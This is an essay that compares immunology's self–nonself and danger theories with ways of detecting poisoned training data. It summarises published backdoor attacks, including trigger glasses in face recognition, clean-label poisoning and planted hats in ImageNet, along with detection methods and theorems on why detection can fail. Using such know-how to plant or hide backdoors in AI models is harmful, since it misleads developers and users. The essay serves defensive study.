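# Immunology's self versus danger debate and the detection of poisoned training data

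## Poisoned training data and the two theories of what the immune system detects

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. To detect the attack, a developer has to find a few bad examples among thousands or billions of good ones. The two broad approaches are to look for examples that differ from normal data and to look for examples that harm the model.

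Immunologists have long had a similar dispute over what sets off an immune response. According to the self–nonself theory, which has dominated the field since the 1950s, the immune system responds to whatever is foreign to the body. In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed danger theory, according to which the immune system responds to signals from stressed or damaged tissue, whether or not anything foreign is present.

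By analogy, an anomaly detector flags training examples that differ from a model of normal data, while a harm-signal detector flags examples linked to an observed, provoked or predicted bad effect on the model. Few people who build such detectors use immune terms, so this grouping is an interpretation of their work, and some methods fit neither group. Immunology mostly offers experience, since its researchers have argued for decades over which cases each theory gets wrong.

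### How training works, and how poison gets in

In the simplest setting, training starts from a list of inputs, each paired with a label, such as a photo with the name of the person in it or an email with the word "spam". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A training program repeatedly runs the inputs through the model, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers then check the model on test data, which they kept out of training. Language models learn mostly from plain text. The model predicts the next word (or piece of a word) in a passage, and the actual next word serves as the label.

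Training adjusts the model's parameters to encode whatever regularities in the data reduce the error. Nobody writes down what the model should do with a given photo, and the procedure does not distinguish genuine regularities from planted ones.

Planting one is often feasible because gathering and labelling data is slow and expensive, so many organisations get it from outside. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, describe the main opportunities for an attacker. A developer may train a model from scratch on data from an untrusted source, use such data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), or outsource all of the training to a contractor who turns out to be hostile.

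The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning lowers the model's general performance. In an early case, researchers showed that spam padded with words from legitimate mail could train a filter to block legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on one or a few inputs the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a pattern, a phrase or a context.

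Poisoning attacks differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. NIST points out that availability poisoning usually shows up in the performance figures that developers already monitor. A targeted attack may corrupt only one prediction in millions, and a backdoor has no effect until someone supplies the trigger.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a building that uses face recognition to admit staff. An attacker adds a few images to the training set, all carrying the same pattern as a trigger and all labelled with the name of someone who has access to most rooms. The trigger can also be a physical object. In the paper's illustration, different people who put on a particular pair of reading glasses are recognised as the same privileged employee, while a different pair has no effect. With pattern triggers, the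 attack succeeded more than 90% of the time using about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000, or roughly one in 12,000. The attacker in these experiments knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and the model still recognised everyone else as before.

Suppose a website trains a filter to recognise abusive comments. Researchers have planted backdoors in toxic-comment detectors, according to NIST, and others have used characters, words and whole sentences as triggers in models that judge the sentiment of a text. A filter with such a backdoor could catch abuse as usual except where the trigger appears, so the site's staff might read thousands of its decisions and find nothing wrong.

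In both examples, someone checking the data might notice that the label is wrong, since the face is not the employee's and the comment is not polite. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls only the examples and someone else labels them correctly, so there is no wrong label to notice. NIST considers this the more realistic threat in many settings, though clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

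### Three theories of what starts an immune response

The Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet gave the self–nonself theory its classic form. In his Nobel lecture, *Immunological recognition of self*, Burnet (1960) asked how a rabbit can react to albumin, a blood protein, from a cow but not to its own. Some patients become resistant even to beef insulin, which differs from human insulin at only a few positions. Burnet concluded that a molecule is foreign only because it differs from the corresponding molecule in the animal that receives it, so the body must hold something to compare it with, which he likened to a dictionary.

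His illustration is close to an algorithm. A computer produces ten million random four-letter strings, and English speakers strike out every English word. The computer stores the rest and reacts to any new string that matches one of them. (There are only 456,976 possible four-letter strings, so ten million draws would produce nearly all of them many times over. There are far more possible molecules and photographs.) On Burnet's account, immune cells called lymphocytes carry randomly generated patterns. Before birth, the body eliminates or blocks the patterns that meet a matching component of the body itself. The remaining patterns can react only to what is foreign.

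Charles Janeway departed from this view in 1989. Grossman (2019), in *Immunological Paradigms, Mechanisms, and Models*, quotes him as holding that immune recognition also involves "certain characteristics or patterns common on infectious organisms but absent from the host". His theory, known as "infectious nonself", appealed partly because it explained why immunologists usually had to mix in bacterial products to get a good antibody response to a foreign protein. If foreignness were enough, the protein alone should have produced one.

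Matzinger (2002), in *An Innate Sense of Danger*, asked why people do not mount immune responses to their food, their gut bacteria or their unborn children, all of them foreign, and why the body does not reject a breast that starts to make new proteins for milk. She proposed that the immune system responds to danger, which she defined as anything that causes tissue stress or destruction. Damaged tissue gives off alarm signals that activate antigen-presenting cells, which pick up material from their surroundings and display it to lymphocytes. She argued that a first response to a substance cannot occur without that activation.

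In this account, a lymphocyte needs both a match with the displayed material and confirmation from the activated cell that displays it. A match without confirmation kills the lymphocyte, which is how the body comes to tolerate harmless things. Aickelin and Cayzer, two computer scientists who wanted to borrow the idea, described a side effect in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (2002). The alarm marks out a zone around the damage, and the immune system may attack anything inside it, including the body's own molecules. Some attacks on bystanders are therefore normal during an infection.

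Danger theory keeps Burnet's idea of an early purge of self-reactive cells, partly because antigen-presenting cells carry their own harmless molecules into every danger zone. Experiments have since challenged all three theories, and *Self or nonself* (Duhamel and Salzet, 2025) reports that immunologists now mostly treat the line between self and nonself as dependent on context.

### The table of predictions

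*The danger theory* (Pradeu and Cooper, 2012) compares the three theories in a table adapted from Matzinger. In the table, "microbial pattern" means the kind of molecule Janeway had in mind, such as lipopolysaccharide, which many bacteria carry on their surface.

| What the body meets | Microbial pattern? | Self–nonself theory | Infectious nonself | Danger theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self, harmless | – | No response | No response | No response |
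| Self, dangerous | – | No response | No response | Response |
| Nonself, harmless | No | Response | No response | No response |
| Nonself, harmless | Yes | Response | Response | No response |
| Nonself, dangerous | No | Response | No response | Response |
| Nonself, dangerous | Yes | Response | Response | Response |

Self–nonself theory and danger theory make different predictions in three of the six rows: the body's own tissue when it is dangerous, harmless foreign matter with microbial patterns, and harmless foreign matter without them. They predict the same response to anything both foreign and dangerous, so observing an ordinary infection cannot show which theory is right.

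The same grid works for training data if "rare" replaces "nonself" and "poisoned" replaces "dangerous". Pradeu and Cooper wrote only about bodies, so this extension is not theirs. The examples come from the face-recognition case.

| Training example | Nearest counterpart in the body | Anomaly detector | Harm-signal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless: a clear photo of an employee, under the right name | Healthy tissue | Passes it, rightly | Passes it, rightly |
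| Rare and harmless: the only photo of an employee with a bandaged face, under the right name | Food, gut bacteria | Flags it, wrongly | Passes it, rightly |
| Rare and poisoned: a stranger with an odd pattern across the picture, under the director's name | A microbe that damages tissue | Flags it, rightly | Flags it, rightly |
| Ordinary-looking and poisoned: an unremarkable photo of the director, under the right name, with changes too slight to notice | The body's own cells under stress | Passes it, wrongly | Flags it, rightly |

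The harm-signal detector gets four cells right and the anomaly detector gets two. This result isn't very impressive, because the rows separate harmful things from harmless ones, and a theory that the immune system detects harm is almost bound to do well in such a table. The harm-signal column also assumes that poison produces a measurable effect in time and that the developer can trace the effect to the right examples. A backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no misbehaviour to observe, so a detector that waits for misbehaviour will miss both poisoned rows. Tracing can also wrongly implicate clean examples because they resemble poisoned ones, as can happen in the danger zone.

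The anomaly column is also oversimplified, because whether an input is rare depends on how one measures rarity. Each layer of a neural network encodes an input as a list of numbers called an internal representation. A photo that looks ordinary to a person can have an internal representation far from those of all the other photos, so an anomaly detector that works on internal representations might still succeed in the fourth row's case.

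The word "foreign" also changes meaning between the two fields. In the body it refers to origin, so a bacterium is genetically foreign however well it blends in. In the table for data it refers to appearance, but clean-label poison comes from outside and looks like legitimate data. Records of where each example came from would match Burnet's idea more closely than a statistical test does. NIST recommends such provenance records, but they fit neither family of detector. A scanner that searches the data for triggers known from past attacks would be the natural counterpart to Janeway's theory, and it doesn't fit either family.

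An anomaly detector also needs a trustworthy sample of normal data. Burnet's purge takes place before birth, when the developing immune cells meet little except self. A dataset scraped from the web has no comparable period, and if the reference sample already contains poison, the detector will treat it as normal. Burnet knew of a biological equivalent, in which experimenters made an animal tolerate foreign cells by introducing them early in life. He took this to mean that they had enlarged the animal's self. Immunologists also disagree about what belongs to the self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Biological Notion of Self and Non-self* lists at least half a dozen definitions, including everything the genome encodes and everything under the skin.

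### Counting a detector's mistakes

Three figures describe how well a detector does. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned. Take a dataset of 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector that flags 120, of which 80 are poisoned:

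- true-positive rate = 80 / 100 = 80%
- false-positive rate = 40 / 900 ≈ 4.4%
- precision = 80 / 120 ≈ 67%

Each of the two rates is calculated from only poisoned or only clean examples. Precision is calculated from both, so it falls as poisoned examples become rarer, even if the two rates stay the same.

An anomaly detector's false-positive rate rises with the number of rare, harmless examples in the dataset. Its true-positive rate falls as the attacker makes more of the poison look ordinary, which is one reason to be careful with a true-positive rate from a test where the attacker didn't try to blend in.

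The definition of a false positive can count against detectors that look for signs of harm, because it includes any flagged example that nobody poisoned. If an annotator accidentally mislabels a photo and the model gets worse as a result, a detector that flags the photo has produced a false positive, even though the photo is harmful and the developer may be glad to remove it.

### What could serve as a danger signal

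The most direct signal is observed misbehaviour. Someone catches the model doing something wrong, and an investigator traces the incident to the training examples behind it. NIST describes one such technique, called poison forensics. It can be used only after an attack has been discovered, which for a backdoor means after somebody has used the trigger.

A fall in test accuracy can come earlier. In RONI, a method proposed for spam filters, the developer adds a candidate example to the training set, checks the model's accuracy, and discards the example if accuracy has dropped. This suits availability poisoning, which aims only to lower accuracy. It is poorly suited to backdoors, because the attackers Chen and colleagues considered try to preserve performance on normal inputs so that this kind of check won't detect the attack. The computation needed to retrain for every candidate also grows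 quickly with model size.

A developer can try to provoke an effect, rather than wait for one, by deliberately changing the training run. For instance, they might leave out a batch of data or push the model to unlearn something, then see which examples are affected oddly or which behaviours vanish. Poison has to change the model to work at all, so the hope is that the right disturbance will reveal it even while the backdoor is inactive.

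The last candidate is a predicted change in behaviour. Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating which training examples most affect a given prediction. A developer could use them to predict how an example would change the model before the change happens. However, NIST reports that researchers have also used influence functions to design poisoned examples.

Aickelin and Cayzer had drawn up a similar list of candidate signals for ordinary computers, including abnormal memory use, inappropriate disk activity and unexpected changes to files. The final entry was "presence of non-self", so they treated foreignness as one danger signal among several rather than as the cause of the response. A developer could likewise treat rarity in training data as one piece of evidence of harm.

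### Who decides what counts as harm

The comparison with the body is weakest here, because animals inherit receptors for damage and neural networks have nothing comparable. *Pattern recognition receptors*, a 2025 review, describes several families of these receptors, including some that detect nucleic acids from damaged cells and others that detect proteins cells release after an injury. Evolution determined which molecules trigger an immune response. For a neural network, a developer has to choose what to measure, on which inputs, and how bad a result must be before it counts.

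Microsoft's chatbot Tay illustrates the difficulty. It was meant to learn language from its users and learned to make offensive statements, which Cinà and colleagues cite as an example of poisoning in practice. Much of what the users typed was probably no more statistically unusual than the rest of the internet. The bot might well have scored better on a measure of how well it imitated its users, and its output was harmful only by a standard that people applied to it.

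Aickelin and Cayzer warned early on that the signal in an artificial system "may have nothing to do with danger". In one of their examples, the signal is a reader's interest in a document. They thought the choice of signal might matter as much as the choice of fitness function, the score an evolutionary algorithm uses to decide which candidates survive.

A bad choice can also make the scheme circular. Pradeu and Cooper raise this objection to danger theory. Allergens provoke strong immune responses without doing any damage themselves. If defenders of the theory reply that the immune system mistakes allergens for a danger, then "danger" has come to mean whatever the immune system responds to. Pradeu and Cooper suggest speaking of damage instead, which researchers can at least define and look for independently. Developers likewise need to define harm before they run the detector, and in a way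 they can check without it.

Even then, the definition covers only the harms that someone thought of. A developer who tests only for wrong names and abusive language will not detect a backdoor that makes a model recommend one company's products.

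## What experiments in immunology show about the two theories

Most of the evidence on danger theory comes from mice. Some of the earliest came from Matzinger's laboratory, which in 1996 revisited a famous experiment that had seemed to support Burnet's theory.

### Newborn mice

In the early 1950s Peter Medawar and his colleagues injected newborn rodents with cells from a genetically different donor. As adults, the animals accepted grafts from that donor. Many immunologists concluded that the immune system learns what belongs to the body during a short period early in life.

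Danger theory does not require such a period, because a T cell (one of the main kinds of lymphocyte) needs confirmation from an activated cell at any age. Matzinger's group therefore suspected that the outcome depended on what was injected. Spleen and bone marrow contain many lymphocytes, which cannot activate a T cell that has never responded before, and very few dendritic cells, the antigen-presenting cells that are best at activating such T cells.

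The group used an inbred mouse strain in which males and females are genetically alike except for the Y chromosome. Female T cells can attack male cells, but only weakly, so a response was hard to provoke. The researchers injected newborn females with about 100,000 male dendritic cells. In a representative experiment, all eight mice grew up with T cells that killed male cells.

The researchers tested whether the dendritic cells had survived until the immune system matured and triggered a response only then. They gave 53 newborns dendritic cells on day 1 and, on day 7, a dose of other male cells that made untreated littermates tolerant. Thirty-five of the 53 did not become tolerant, so their T cells must have responded within the first week of life.

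Adults could also become tolerant if the dose was large enough, in this case 500 million spleen cells. A newborn has so few T cells that a standard injection of five million spleen cells supplies about 100 non-activating cells per T cell. In an adult, the same injection supplies fewer than one non-activating cell for every ten T cells.

The experiment is good evidence against a fixed window for learning self. It's weaker evidence for danger theory, because the researchers varied the type and number of cells but did not injure any tissue, and because Janeway's theory also gives antigen-presenting cells the decisive role. The results are also compatible with Burnet's purge, since the group thought that donor cells that settle in the body help keep it tolerant afterwards, partly through the ordinary elimination of developing T cells.

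Forsthuber, Yip and Lehmann (1996), in *Induction of TH1 and TH2 Immunity in Neonatal Mice*, repeated a version of the classic experiment that uses a foreign protein. They found that the supposedly tolerant newborn mice had mounted a vigorous TH2 response, which favours antibodies over direct attack on cells. If that holds generally, some earlier experiments reported tolerance where there was an immune response that nobody had measured.

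### Dying cells and uric acid

Matzinger's laboratory next looked for the alarm signal that starts an immune response. Cells die mainly by apoptosis or necrosis. In apoptosis, the normal kind of cell death, a cell usually stays sealed until other cells clear it away. In necrosis, which follows injury, the cell's outer membrane fails and its contents spill out. *How dying cells alert the immune system to danger* (Kono and Rock, 2008) describes how the body simply removes cells that have died naturally, but mobilises defence and repair when cells die from injury.

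In 1999 the laboratory reported that signals from stressed, virus-infected or necrotic cells activated dendritic cells, while healthy and apoptotic cells did not. The researchers then injected mice with the activating substances and an antigen (a substance that lymphocytes can recognise), and the mice mounted an immune response to the antigen. Material from injured cells could therefore replace the bacterial products that immunologists usually mixed with antigens.

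In *Molecular identification of a danger signal that alerts the immune system*, Shi and colleagues (2003) identified the molecule responsible as uric acid, a waste product present in every cell. They irradiated mouse cells, separated the contents into fractions and used mass spectrometry to find the active ingredient, as Toma recounts in *Uric acid speaks of danger*. Injecting uric acid with an antigen strengthened the response of CD8 T cells, the type that kills other cells.

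Removing uric acid was the more informative test. When the researchers eliminated it in living mice, the response to antigens from injured cells weakened, but the response to antigens on already active dendritic cells did not. The treatment had therefore removed something that acts earlier, when injury activates the dendritic cell, rather than simply disabling the T cells.

How far this applies to people is less clear. According to *Role of Damage-Associated Molecular Pattern/Cell Death Pathways in Vaccine-Induced Immunity*, dissolved uric acid provokes inflammation in rodents but has no significant effect in humans, where only high concentrations of the crystallised form cause inflammation. *Danger or Salvation?*, a 2026 review of damage signals in cancer therapy, still counts uric acid as an important one.

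The evidence is weaker for heat shock proteins, which cells make under stress and which were once the standard example of a danger signal. Several groups suggested that bacterial molecules might have contaminated the supposedly pure samples, in which case the experiments had measured a response to something foreign. Other studies found that some of these proteins calm inflammation. Pradeu and Cooper quote two researchers who conceded in 2011 that the evidence for them as danger signals "is weak at best".

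### Rejection without danger

If damage starts every immune response, the immune system should not reject a graft that has healed. Bingaman and colleagues (2000), in *Vigorous allograft rejection in the absence of danger*, tested this by transplanting skin and hearts into mice that had no T cells and so could not reject them. After the grafts had healed well, they supplied T cells, either by direct transfer or through a bone graft that let the cells build up at a natural rate. The T cells vigorously rejected the transplants, although the transplants showed no evidence of inflammation.

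A defender of danger theory could answer that a faint danger signal persisted undetected. Oberbarnscheidt, Zeng and colleagues (2014), in *Non-self recognition by monocytes initiates allograft rejection*, avoided this problem by holding the damage constant. They transplanted mouse hearts either within a strain or between strains. Both kinds of transplant involved the same surgery and the same interruption of blood supply, so both should have produced much the same danger signals.

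In one set of heart transplant experiments, the recipients had no lymphocytes, so only the more primitive, innate part of the immune system could react. In the foreign hearts, white blood cells called monocytes kept turning into mature dendritic cells for at least six weeks, and most of those cells made IL-12, a molecule that steers T cells towards attack. In hearts from the same strain, monocytes turned into mature dendritic cells only briefly, and fewer than 5% of the mature cells made IL-12.

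The researchers then gave the recipients T cells that could recognise only one protein, ovalbumin from egg white. Here is what happened to three kinds of heart:

| Transplanted heart | Surgical damage? | Can the T cells recognise it? | Otherwise foreign? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's strain, with ovalbumin | Yes | Yes | No | All still beating at 42 days |
| Partly foreign strain, with ovalbumin | Yes | Yes | Yes | T cells invaded all six; two stopped beating |
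| Partly foreign strain, without ovalbumin | Yes | No | Yes | No rejection |

Damage plus a match was therefore not enough. The innate cells also had to react to the heart as foreign, which is close to Janeway's view but with another animal's tissue in place of a microbe. Two failures in six is a small number, but T cells invaded all six, which supports the same reading. Monocytes also still responded to foreign hearts in mice lacking either of two components of the damage-signalling pathways, which does not support danger theory. The experiment could not show that damage is unnecessary, because every heart had some. Bingaman's healed grafts are better evidence on that point.

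Matzinger attributed graft rejection to the injury caused by surgery. Pradeu and Cooper object that surgeons can graft a patient's own skin without provoking rejection. This objection is weaker than it looks, because danger theory accepts that T cells that react to the body's own tissue are removed early, and so predicts that few remain that could recognise the patient's skin. Their other example, that neighbouring colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* reject each other in nature without surgery, is harder to answer.

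### Microbes and tumours

Some microbial molecules can provoke an immune response without any damage. Pradeu and Cooper credit the immunologist Russell Vance with this objection to the danger theory. Vance also asked what activates the first cells to respond. Those cells release the early inflammatory signals, so inflammation cannot have activated them.

Matzinger's group had listed microbial products among the possible alarm signals by 1996. Including them lets her theory fit the evidence, but removes much of the difference between it and Janeway's. She later suggested that both microbial molecules and damage signals might expose normally hidden water-repelling surfaces, and that the immune system might respond to those surfaces. Pradeu and Cooper call the idea stimulating but speculative.

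The immune system responds to tumours and eliminates many of them, which contradicts the premise of one of Matzinger's arguments for danger theory. She argued that the immune system does not respond to tumours, and that only her theory explained why, because tumours are healthy, growing cells that do not normally die by necrosis or send out alarm signals.

The danger theory could still explain immune responses to tumours if tumours send alarm signals. There is some support for this in fruit flies, where tumours and sterile wounds activate the same signalling pathway. But this version contradicts Matzinger's own prediction, and a theory that can explain both a response and its absence doesn't predict which will occur. Pradeu and Cooper also think that altered molecules on the tumour explain the response better than damage does.

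*The danger theory of immunity revisited* (2024) describes cancer cells and disease-causing viruses that suppress the damage signals that would reveal them. A tumour that gives off few damage signals may therefore still be harmful. Attackers use a similar tactic when they preserve a poisoned model's normal performance.

### Foreign things that the body keeps

Self–nonself theory also has trouble explaining some cases, such as pregnancy. A fetus carries the father's genes as well as the mother's, yet her immune system usually tolerates it. Duhamel and Salzet cite a study that found male fetal cells in mothers' blood as much as 27 years after the birth. Specialised immune cells in the uterus actively promote the survival of fetal tissue, so the tolerance isn't just a failure to detect foreign cells.

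Gut bacteria are a problem for both theories, because the immune system responds to them continuously but in a tightly controlled way. Some of those bacteria can provoke a strong response if they move to another part of the intestine, even without causing damage. The immune response therefore seems to depend on where something is, as well as on what it is and what it does.

Danger theory does much better with sterile injury, in which tissue becomes inflamed without infection. Gout is a clear example, since its uric acid crystals form from the body's own waste. Silicosis, a lung disease caused by mineral dust, is a less clear one because silica comes from outside the body. *Pattern recognition receptors* treats the explanation of sterile inflammation as a main strength of Matzinger's danger theory.

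### Cells that suppress the response

In their simple form, both theories try to explain what starts an immune response. The body also has cells that restrain it, called regulatory T cells. Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for identifying these cells and a gene that controls their development.

In his key experiment, in the 1990s, Sakaguchi took T cells from healthy mice, removed one subset, and transferred the rest to mice that had no T cells of their own. The recipients developed autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. They did not develop it when he also transferred the missing subset soon enough. Brunkow and Ramsdell studied a strain of mice with a fatal disease in which the immune system runs out of control, and traced the disease to a defect in a gene called *Foxp3*. Later work showed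 that regulatory T cells depend on this gene.

The transfer experiment is hard for Burnet's theory to explain because the healthy donors must already have carried T cells that could attack their own tissue. The purge of such cells had therefore been incomplete, and something else had kept the remaining ones in check. Danger theory also has trouble with the result, since the researchers provoked the disease by removing a restraint, without first injuring the organs that were attacked. Pradeu and Cooper add that inflammation and damage do not seem to activate regulatory T cells, so danger theory does not satisfactorily explain when suppression begins.

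Foreign organisms even help produce the suppression. Duhamel and Salzet describe how gut bacteria, including *Bacteroides fragilis* and some *Clostridium* species, influence the development of regulatory T cells and so protect against inflammatory disease. We could not predict this by classifying single items as self or nonself, or as safe or dangerous. The effect of one item depends on how others have already changed the system, which is also true of training examples.

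### Is "danger" circular?

The tumour episode shows why critics have accused danger theory of explaining everything after the fact. Besides allergens, Pradeu and Cooper object to how the theory handles transplants. A transplanted kidney is useful to the patient, yet the operation counts as dangerous under the theory because the surgeon cuts tissue. Matzinger and her colleagues also use "danger", "stress", "injury" and "necrosis" interchangeably, although a cell can die by necrosis without harming the surrounding tissue. Arthur Silverstein and Noel Rose objected that the word "danger" implies purpose, since cells cannot know what will turn out to be dangerous.

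Speaking of "damage" instead helps only if researchers specify what would count as a damage signal. Kono and Rock proposed four tests, which Pradeu and Cooper summarise:

- The molecule must work when highly purified.
- Contamination with microbial molecules must not explain its effect.
- It must work at concentrations that actually occur in injured or diseased tissue.
- Removing or blocking it should, ideally, stop dead cells from having their usual effect.

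Few candidate danger signals had passed all four tests when Kono and Rock wrote. Uric acid does well on removal, at least in mice. It is weakest on concentration, since Oberbarnscheidt and colleagues describe it as strengthening T-cell responses when present in more than normal amounts. Heat shock proteins do poorly on contamination.

Researchers have also looked for receptors that detect damage, which lets them study the signal without waiting to see whether an immune response follows. Cancer Research UK's *First immune 'danger receptor' found* (2009) reported a receptor that alerts the immune system to abnormal cell death. By 2012 other work had found that DNGR-1, a receptor for necrotic cells, binds F-actin, a structural protein normally hidden inside the cell.

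Defining damage independently answers the charge of circularity, but it also makes the claim that damage causes *every* immune response testable, and the graft experiments are strong evidence against that claim. If damage always caused a response, immune responses would also be hard to stop, because they often damage tissue themselves and each one would set off the next. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that damage can start or strengthen a response.

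### What recent reviews keep from each theory

*The danger theory of immunity revisited* describes an immune response as requiring both antigenicity, meaning that T cells or antibodies can recognise the target, and adjuvanticity, the additional signals that arise from tissue damage. The account also includes microbial molecules and certain stress-related molecules. As evidence from patients, the review considers inherited immune defects and the ways tumours and viruses suppress damage signals.

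A T cell that has escaped the purge can recognise the body's own molecules, so antigenicity is not quite the same as foreignness. But the purge removes many such cells, which makes the remaining ones more likely to recognise foreign targets. Burnet's distinction between self and nonself is therefore still part of the theory. The work by Oberbarnscheidt and colleagues suggests that the distinction also matters in a second way, since foreign tissue supplied some of the additional signal that the review attributes to damage. In *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family*, Matzinger (1994) raised the possibility that the immune system does not distinguish self from nonself at all, which now looks too strong.

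An immune system that responds only when it detects both a match and an alarm spares harmless things, but an invader can escape by avoiding either one. A developer who removed training examples only if they were both unusual and linked to harm would likewise get fewer false positives but miss more poison.

Duhamel and Salzet regard the self–nonself distinction as a useful approximation in transplant medicine and in preventing autoimmunity, and they accept that eliminating self-reactive cells underlies much of immunity. They reject the distinction as a general explanation because immune responses depend too heavily on the condition of the tissue, the resident microbes and the person's age.

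These qualifications matter most for autoimmune disease. Healthy animals have self-reactive lymphocytes that survived the purge, so the survival of such a cell is not enough to cause disease, as it would be on the simplest reading of Burnet. The 2024 review places the purge in a hierarchy of safeguards that it calls close to fail-safe, along with the inactivation of cells that survive the purge. Regulatory T cells provide a further check. Disease usually develops only when several of these safeguards fail or are overwhelmed.

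An infection can help cause autoimmunity. In rheumatic fever, antibodies against a protein of the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes* also bind to proteins in the heart because they resemble the bacterial protein, and the resulting inflammation damages the heart's valves. The original target was foreign and the infection was dangerous, so both theories would predict the initial response.

Persistent damage can also contribute to autoimmunity. *Immunogenic cell death as driver of autoimmunity in granulomatosis with polyangiitis*, a review of a disease that inflames blood vessels, gives the danger model's explanation, in which the body displays more of its own material, or an altered form of it, while injured cells keep releasing alarm signals. Duhamel and Salzet describe safeguards weakening together in old age. The thymus, where T cells develop, shrinks and supplies fewer new ones, immune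 regulation becomes less reliable, and chronic inflammation exposes or modifies the body's own molecules. Older people can then become more prone to both infection and autoimmunity.

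## What can be proved about separating poisoned from clean data

Immunologists have to test their theories on animals, where the real cause of a result may be something nobody measured. Data poisoning researchers can prove theorems as well as run experiments. Some of the theorems seem to contradict each other, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the defender already knows.

### A backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

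Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photos in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Models trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a photo of something else. Yet the doctored photos kept their correct labels and looked fairly realistic, and hats already occur now and then in the collection. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data at all, since adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".

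Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They argue from examples and don't state a formal theorem, but a small case makes the claim precise.

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails. Twenty of them have the code "KX-41" in the subject line. All twenty are harmless and have the label "not spam", and the filter learns to let through anything with the code. There are two possible histories:

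- The company's help desk puts the code on its replies and wants the filter to let them through.
- A spammer sent the twenty emails and plans to put the code on spam later.

The twenty emails can be the same in both histories, character for character. A detector that receives only the dataset must then flag them with the same probability, q, in both. It is wrong with probability q in the first history and 1 − q in the second, so if the two are equally likely, its chance of error is

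(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2

which is no better than a coin toss. A cleverer algorithm can't help, because q cancels out.

Measuring the effect on the model doesn't distinguish the two histories either, because in both the filter passes a known spam email once somebody adds the code. The company may be happy to use the code as a password if outsiders can't learn it, but if they can, the filter has a security hole, whether or not anyone planted it. To tell whether the emails are poisoned, the company needs to know where they came from or decide what the code should do, and the dataset doesn't contain either answer.

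### Knowing exactly what is normal

An anomaly detector has a model of normal data in addition to the dataset. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider the most favourable case, in which the detector receives the exact probability distribution of clean examples, P₀. It must decide whether a training set of N examples is clean or whether an attacker drew some of them from another distribution, P_b, which the detector does not receive.

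The theorem covers only attacks in which the two distributions are very different. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Pichler and colleagues require TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β, where β can be tiny. A detector whose error probability is at most α against every such pair can exist only if

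N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α) )

where |X| is the number of possible examples. If that number is infinite, no detector can guarantee better than guessing. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the minimum is about ten examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, it is about 10³⁶⁹⁷ images.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that every possible image is equally likely in clean data, and that poisoned images are drawn uniformly at random from a secret thousandth of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999. But someone who sees a few thousand images and doesn't know the secret set can't detect the poison, because no single image would be unusual in clean data. Only repeated images could reveal it, and repeats become common only when the number of poisoned images approaches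 the square root of the size of the secret set.

Real photos are nothing like this, and the theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every detector fails on some combination of clean data and attack, and the attack need not change the model's behaviour. Particular detectors can therefore work on particular datasets, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge, but their designers have to assume something about the attack. For example, the guarantee of the certified detector *RPP* (2026) covers only triggers within a certain range of sizes.

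If the detector also receives P_b, the task becomes a standard statistical test. The lowest possible error is

½ − ½ TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ)

where P₁ is the mixture of clean and poisoned data and the superscript means N independent draws. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a detector with only a sample of clean data can come arbitrarily close to this error, given a large enough sample, but only if the possible distributions belong to a family for which unusual data are learnable. A clean sample is therefore not enough for an anomaly detector without some restriction on what clean and poisoned data can look like. The impossibility result holds however large the clean sample is.

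### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues proposed assuming that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. They wanted an assumption that an attacker could not easily break. Many existing defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal representations, and others assume that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data. Attackers can design poison to violate either assumption.

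To measure strength, they consider models trained on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with a given feature when the training subset contains exactly k examples with that feature. The output is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photo of a rare dog breed helps a model considerably with that breed, while one more photo with some sky in it changes very little. If p examples contain the trigger and each model trains on a share α of the data, the assumption is that

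s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature that occurs in p examples.

The justification is that a working trigger must raise g from a low g(0) to a high g(p), so the curve has to be steep somewhere. If a natural feature had a steeper curve, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the planted one instead. A developer might disagree if flagging the natural feature meant losing the only photos of a rare breed.

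The detector follows from the definition. For each example, the researchers estimate how much the presence of every other training example raises the model's output on it. Examples with the trigger should raise one another's outputs. The detector therefore looks for the group G of p examples with the highest score:

score(G) = sum over z in G of (average effect on z of examples in G − average effect on z of examples outside G)

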